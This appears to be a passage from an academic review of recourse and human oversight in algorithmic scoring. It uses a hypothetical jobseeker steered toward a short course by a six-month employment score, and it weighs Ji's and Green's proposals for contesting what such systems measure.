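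Ji writes mostly about choices such as what to study, but two of the paper's criticisms apply here. The first is that research on human oversight concentrates on the official who uses the system and neglects the person it affects. The second is that research on recourse (what someone can do to get a different result) usually begins after somebody else has decided what counts as a good result.

Suppose an employment office scores jobseekers on their chance of finding work within six months, and pays for short courses that raise the score. A woman receives a full explanation of her score, corrects a mistake in her record and wins her appeal. The office now offers her a bookkeeping course. She wanted to train as a nurse, which takes three years, but the appeal process gives her no way to argue that the chance of finding work within six months is the wrong thing to measure.

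Ji argues from philosophy and examples and doesn't measure how often this happens. The objection has little force when a program has wrongly stopped someone's benefit, because that person wants the money and doesn't dispute the benefit's purpose. It is much stronger when a score determines which kinds of life an institution will support. Ji's remedies include recording the assumptions behind a recommendation and giving people a second chance when the recommended path fails.

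Green's public review could also help, because people could object to the six-month target before the office scored anyone. But he admits that involving the public properly is still an unsolved problem. The woman who wants to be a nurse, for example, may not hear about the review.
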